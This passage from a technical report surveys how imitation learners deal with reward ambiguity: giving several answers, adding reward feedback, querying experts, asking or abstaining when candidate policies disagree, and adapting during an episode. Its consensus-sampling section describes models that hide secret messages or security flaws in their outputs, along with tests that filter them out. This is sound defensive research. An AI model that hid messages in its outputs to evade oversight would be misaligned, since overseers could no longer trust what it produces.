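Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, but it isn't always harmful. Suppose the office example also includes a reward function that accepts both the desk and the door in every office. Deliveries to the desk can't rule this function out, but the robot loses nothing by keeping it in the class, because the desk is right under both it and the desk-only function. Permanent ambiguity reduces what the learner can guarantee only when no single answer is right under all the remaining reward functions.

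The three-state example has this harmful kind of ambiguity. If the recordings included the context, the learner would have two reward functions to consider and would make at most one mistake. Without the context, it can guarantee only half of the maximum value, however many recordings it has.

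## Asking, abstaining, adapting or giving several answers

In the three-state example, the learner could get the full value instead of half if it sent a robot to each destination and were scored only on the better result. Seeing a single reward or asking the expert one question would also be enough. These options also help in larger problems, but each needs something the learner may not have.

### Several answers

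Chakraborty and Ma study the single-decision tasks of the previous section, but let the learner return k answers and count only the best one. A programmer, for example, could run two suggested programs and keep whichever passes the tests. As before, the learner never sees a reward and must come within ε of the demonstrator, who gives one answer per question.

They explain the benefit with one question and two possible answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% for ε = 0.01. A learner that gives each answer half the time falls two percentage points short, twice the permitted loss ε. To do better while giving only one answer, it has to find out which answer the demonstrator slightly prefers. It takes about 1,700 demonstrations for the more common answer to be the right one with 95% probability, and about 170,000 for ε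 = 0.001. Reducing the permitted loss tenfold therefore requires a hundred times as many demonstrations, which is the 1/ε² rate.

A learner that returns both answers is always right and needs no demonstrations. With more questions and answers, it still has to learn which answers to include, but it no longer has to measure small preferences. Its errors come mainly from possibilities that the demonstrations haven't covered yet. The total probability of these possibilities falls in proportion to 1/m after m demonstrations, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations to reach error ε.

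Chakraborty and Ma's learning rule extends the weight-update rule. If every answer is either right or wrong, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward function a weight of 1 at the start.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose accepting functions have the most weight. Choose each further answer to add the most weight from functions that accept none of the earlier ones.
3. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, multiply the weight of a function by 1 + k/4 if it accepts that answer and none of the learner's. Multiply it by 3/4 if it accepts one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrator's.

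With two answers, a reward function's weight is multiplied by 1.5 when the learner does worse than the demonstrator under that function, and by 0.75 when it does better. The total weight never grows, because the functions that lose weight are together at least twice as heavy as those that gain. If the learner does worse on one question and better on another under the same function, that function's weight still rises, by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125. The learner therefore can't fall far behind under any function, because that function's weight would then exceed the total. With 1,000 functions, it falls behind by at most 17 answers overall, however many questions there are and however poor the demonstrator is.

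With one answer, the two groups of functions may have equal total weight. The factors that multiply their weights must then average 1, as 1.5 and 0.5 do, so their product is below 1. A function can therefore lose weight while the learner is falling behind under it, which is why the one-answer bound depends on the demonstrator's mistakes.

The learner may also want to match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at once, rather than under one that is fixed in advance but unknown. For 1,000 reward functions, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, Chakraborty and Ma's bounds give these numbers of demonstrations, whatever the demonstrator's quality:

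| Answers per question | One fixed reward function | Every reward function at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 3,500 |

The 1/ε rate still holds under the stronger requirement, but the further gain from giving many answers can disappear. For a fixed reward function, there is a small chance that an unlucky set of demonstrations makes the learner do worse than the expert. With 1,000 functions there are 1,000 such chances, and the bound for extra answers doesn't reduce them. Chakraborty and Ma prove that this is a real obstacle for some reward classes. For any k, when ε is small compared with 1/k, the number of demonstrations has to grow with the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

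Giving several answers helps only if somebody can recognise the best one. A user who picks at random between the two-answer learner's answers is again right half the time. Many tasks also don't allow a second answer. A delivery robot can propose two routes to a person who knows the building, but it can't take both.

### Reward feedback

A learner that sees rewards can find a good policy by trial and error, even without demonstrations. Demonstrations can still speed up learning, especially when rewards are rare. Tennenholtz and colleagues use both by subtracting a penalty from the learner's reward when it behaves differently from the demonstrations.

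If a context shift reduces x₁ from 70% of episodes in the demonstrations to 30% in use, the expert's rule ends in B only 30% of the time, so this penalty wrongly favours the opposite rule.

To correct this, Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight the recordings, a method they call corrective trajectory sampling. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Measure how often the current policy visits each state and takes each action.
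2. Find weights for the recorded trajectories that bring their average as close as possible to the current policy. In practice, the learner draws several sets of weights at random and keeps the closest.
3. Compute the penalty from the difference that remains.
4. Improve the policy on the reward minus this penalty.

The weights apply to whole trajectories because the context stays the same throughout an episode. If recordings that end in B get a total weight of 0.3, the expert's rule has no penalty. As long as every context in use also occurred in the demonstrations, some weighting removes the penalty for the expert's policy, so the policy with the highest reward is still the best after the penalty.

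In the three-state example, though, the learner can find weights that match any rule at A, including "always B", so only the reward determines which rule it chooses. The recordings can affect the choice more in larger tasks, where no weighting reproduces behaviour that never occurs in them. For example, a robot that feeds a patient would receive a penalty for holding the spoon in a position that appears in no recording.

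Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the best solution after on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. The proof requires the learner to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in every round, with increasing accuracy. They leave open whether the recordings make learning any faster.

Their experiments suggest that recordings help. In four simulated care tasks, a robot fed, dressed or bathed a patient, or helped the patient drink. The researchers shifted the distributions of patients' sizes, impairments and preferences by a small or a large amount, and gave the learner only a sparse reward. In all four tasks, learning with the recordings, with or without reweighting, produced better policies than the same algorithm without them. The size of the shift strongly affected success in feeding, dressing and drinking, where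 the patient's body and movements determine where the robot has to go. Reweighting often helped in these three tasks.

They also returned to the recommender simulation in which imitation without reward had produced a catastrophic policy. With a reward signal and reweighting, the learner could improve using the same kind of shifted recordings. These results are averages over five runs in simulators, so they are evidence that the method can work, but little evidence of how much it would save elsewhere.

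A learner that finds the right candidate by trial and error also has to try some wrong ones, and the guarantee doesn't account for these failed attempts. In the three-state example they waste one episode, but trying a wrong policy on a real patient may be unacceptable.

### Questions to the expert

The learner can avoid some of these failures by asking the expert what to do. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that for some problems, asking has no efficient substitute. Their learner knows a small set of functions, one of which gives the expert's expected total reward after each action in each state, but it doesn't know which one.

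Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can enter room 1 or room 2. The expert always enters room 1 and earns a reward of 1 there. Room 2 has two levers. In one possible environment only the left lever earns 1, and in the other only the right lever does. The expert never enters room 2, so the recordings are identical in both environments.

A robot that chooses only by value rates the rooms equally, since an expert would earn 1 in either. It enters room 2 half the time and has to guess there. In at least one of the environments it guesses wrong at least half the time, so it loses at least 1/4 in that environment, even with unlimited recordings. In a problem with two environments and three states, Viano and colleagues prove the same loss of 1/4 for learners that derive their policy from value functions in this way.

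This result doesn't cover every learner that relies on recordings. A robot that copied the expert's first move would always enter room 1 and lose nothing. But copying takes many recordings when there are many starting states, because they have to show the expert's move in nearly all of those states. Viano and colleagues prove that any learner without access to the expert may then need on the order of X/ε recordings, where X is the number of states. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000. In their construction, one question in a state the expert never visits identifies the true value function.

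Their general algorithm learns one step at a time. It follows the policy learned so far, queries the expert for the actions it would take in the states reached, and uses the answers to choose a policy for the next step. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of states, but it can still be large because the bound grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, when the scale of the total reward is fixed, and with 1/ε⁴.

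In another construction by Viano and colleagues, a learner that can ask questions and knows the exact reward function still needs on the order of X/ε rounds of interaction. It knows which states are good but not which actions lead there. The small sample sizes in the previous section therefore don't carry over to tasks with several steps and unknown transitions.

A learner can also ask for a demonstration under different conditions, instead of asking about single actions. For example, closing the motorway could reveal whether the driver who always takes it cares about speed or dislikes traffic lights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing such conditions. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then wherever they would reveal most about the parts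 of the reward that remain uncertain and matter for acting well. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the others tested. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are.

Questions help only if the expert can answer them. An expert who has never been in room 2 may not know which lever to pull. In the tail-light example, no good rule relies on position alone, so the driver can't give the learner one.

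### Asking only when candidates disagree

An expert's time is valuable, so the learner should ask only when the answer might matter. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use disagreement among the candidate policies to decide when to ask. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

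Suppose one candidate turns left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another chooses each with probability 0.5. The learner uses the lower probability for each turn, so it turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.3 and asks with the remaining 0.2. In the three-state example, the expert's rule and the opposite rule never agree, so the lower probability is 0 for both destinations and the learner always asks. If the answer comes with its context, it rules out one of the candidates, and the learner doesn't need to ask again.

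A candidate counts as leading if its current probability is at least α times the total probability of that candidate and all more probable ones. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.1, only the first two qualify. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the third and makes the learner more cautious.

The true demonstrator stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial probability. For w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this bound is 99%. While the demonstrator stays there, the learner never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, but it can take other actions slightly more often than the demonstrator would. If the first candidate in the example is the true demonstrator, a right turn happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.36, instead of 0.3. These differences could add up over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that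 events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the learner in control. Unlike most guarantees for imitation, theirs doesn't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

They also prove that the learner asks less often over time, but the bound is far too loose to be useful for planning. It limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With four actions and the numbers above, the limit is about 10²⁰, so the learner could ask at every step for longer than anyone would run it.

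The learner asked far less in a simulation. A travel agent chose restaurants for three demanding clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether a restaurant should have a Michelin star. There were about half a million candidate policies for the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked an average of 487 times, which was about 4% of the steps that required a recommendation, and no client left. However, the agent's true policy was among the candidates, and the simulated clients judged recommendations by the agent's own probabilities.

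The method fails if all leading candidates share an error. If they all mistake a new kind of brake light for a street lamp, they all drive on, so the learner doesn't ask. Cohen and colleagues assume that one candidate is exactly right, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. If α is too large, the learner may discard the true demonstrator early, and if it is too small, unlikely candidates cause many unnecessary questions.

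### Abstaining without an expert

When there is nobody to ask, the learner can decline to act. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method for combining k models when at least s of them are safe but it isn't known which. They developed it for generative models that might hide a secret message or a security flaw in their output, but it works for any probability distributions. For policies, an output could be an action or the plan for a whole episode.

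The algorithm draws an output from the uniform mixture and looks up the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and otherwise tries again. After R failed attempts, it abstains.

Suppose two of three policies are safe. One chooses action a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and the other chooses a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. The third always chooses a dangerous action. The uniform mixture of the three chooses the dangerous action a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never accepts it, because the two smallest probabilities the policies assign to it are both 0. Each attempt has a total probability of 0.4 of producing either a or b, so the algorithm abstains 60% of the time if it is allowed one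 attempt (R = 1) and about 8% of the time if it is allowed five (R = 5).

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the safest s models. If that average is 0.001, five attempts keep the risk at or below 0.005, however unsafe the other models are. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is Cohen and colleagues' rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking.

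In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a 20-digit number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the source hiding the number gave its own picture probability 1 and all others 0.

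The algorithm needs safe models that often produce the same outputs. If two safe models never overlap, it may have nothing to accept. The candidate sets in this report often have this problem. If the only candidates are the expert's rule and the opposite rule, s can be at most 1, and the learner always abstains. The same happens with the 24 candidates for four contexts, because no action has positive probability under all of them. If abstaining earns nothing, this is worse than the uniform mixture, which earns 1/4.

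Agreement also gives no protection when every model gives the same unsafe output, because the algorithm accepts it. In another simulation, the hostile source hid a message in 64-bit strings. The algorithm suppressed long messages well but did little against a one-bit message, because the safe sources produced that bit by chance about half the time.

Abstaining must itself be safe. A robot can leave a parcel where it is, but a car in motorway traffic can't stop choosing actions.

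### Adapting during an episode

A learner that can't ask or abstain may still get useful evidence while it acts. The robot with two keys, for example, can see that the first has failed and switch to the second. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard reinforcement learning can miss policies that adapt in this way.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. An agent with access to the correct label needs no memory, so a standard algorithm learns to give one fixed answer per picture. On a new picture, it may repeat the same wrong answer at every step. Ghosh and colleagues found that an agent that worked down its list of likely labels performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures.

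Suppose the learner assigns three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If it always guesses the first label, it never finds the right one in one episode out of five. Drawing a label at the start and keeping it, as a mixture of three fixed policies would, does no better. Without a memory of earlier guesses, the learner makes about 1.27 wrong guesses on average at best. If it instead tries the labels in order from most to least likely, it averages 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 wrong guesses.

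An adaptive policy can beat every mixture of the candidates because each candidate is designed as if the environment were already known, so it has no reason to gather evidence or adapt to it. Ghosh and colleagues model the learner's problem by starting each episode with a random draw from the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities given the data. The learner sees the state but not which environment was drawn. They prove that a policy's value in this model equals its expected value in use, provided the initial probabilities are right. The best policy may depend on everything seen so far in the episode.

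Adapting would help in the three-state example if the robot could see whether its destination gives reward and move to the other one if it doesn't. At γ = 0.9, a robot that chose wrong first would lose only the step it spent there and still earn 0.81 out of a possible 0.9, so it could guarantee 90% of the maximum instead of half. In the original example, the robot sees no reward and can't leave its destination, so memory doesn't help.

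Evidence can also come too late. A robot that discovers a ledge by driving off it can't then try the other route. If the initial probabilities are wrong, the learner may also check the true possibility last or never. The best adaptive policy can be found exactly only for very small problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of policies, which did better than standard methods on several games in Procgen, a benchmark of games with randomly generated levels.
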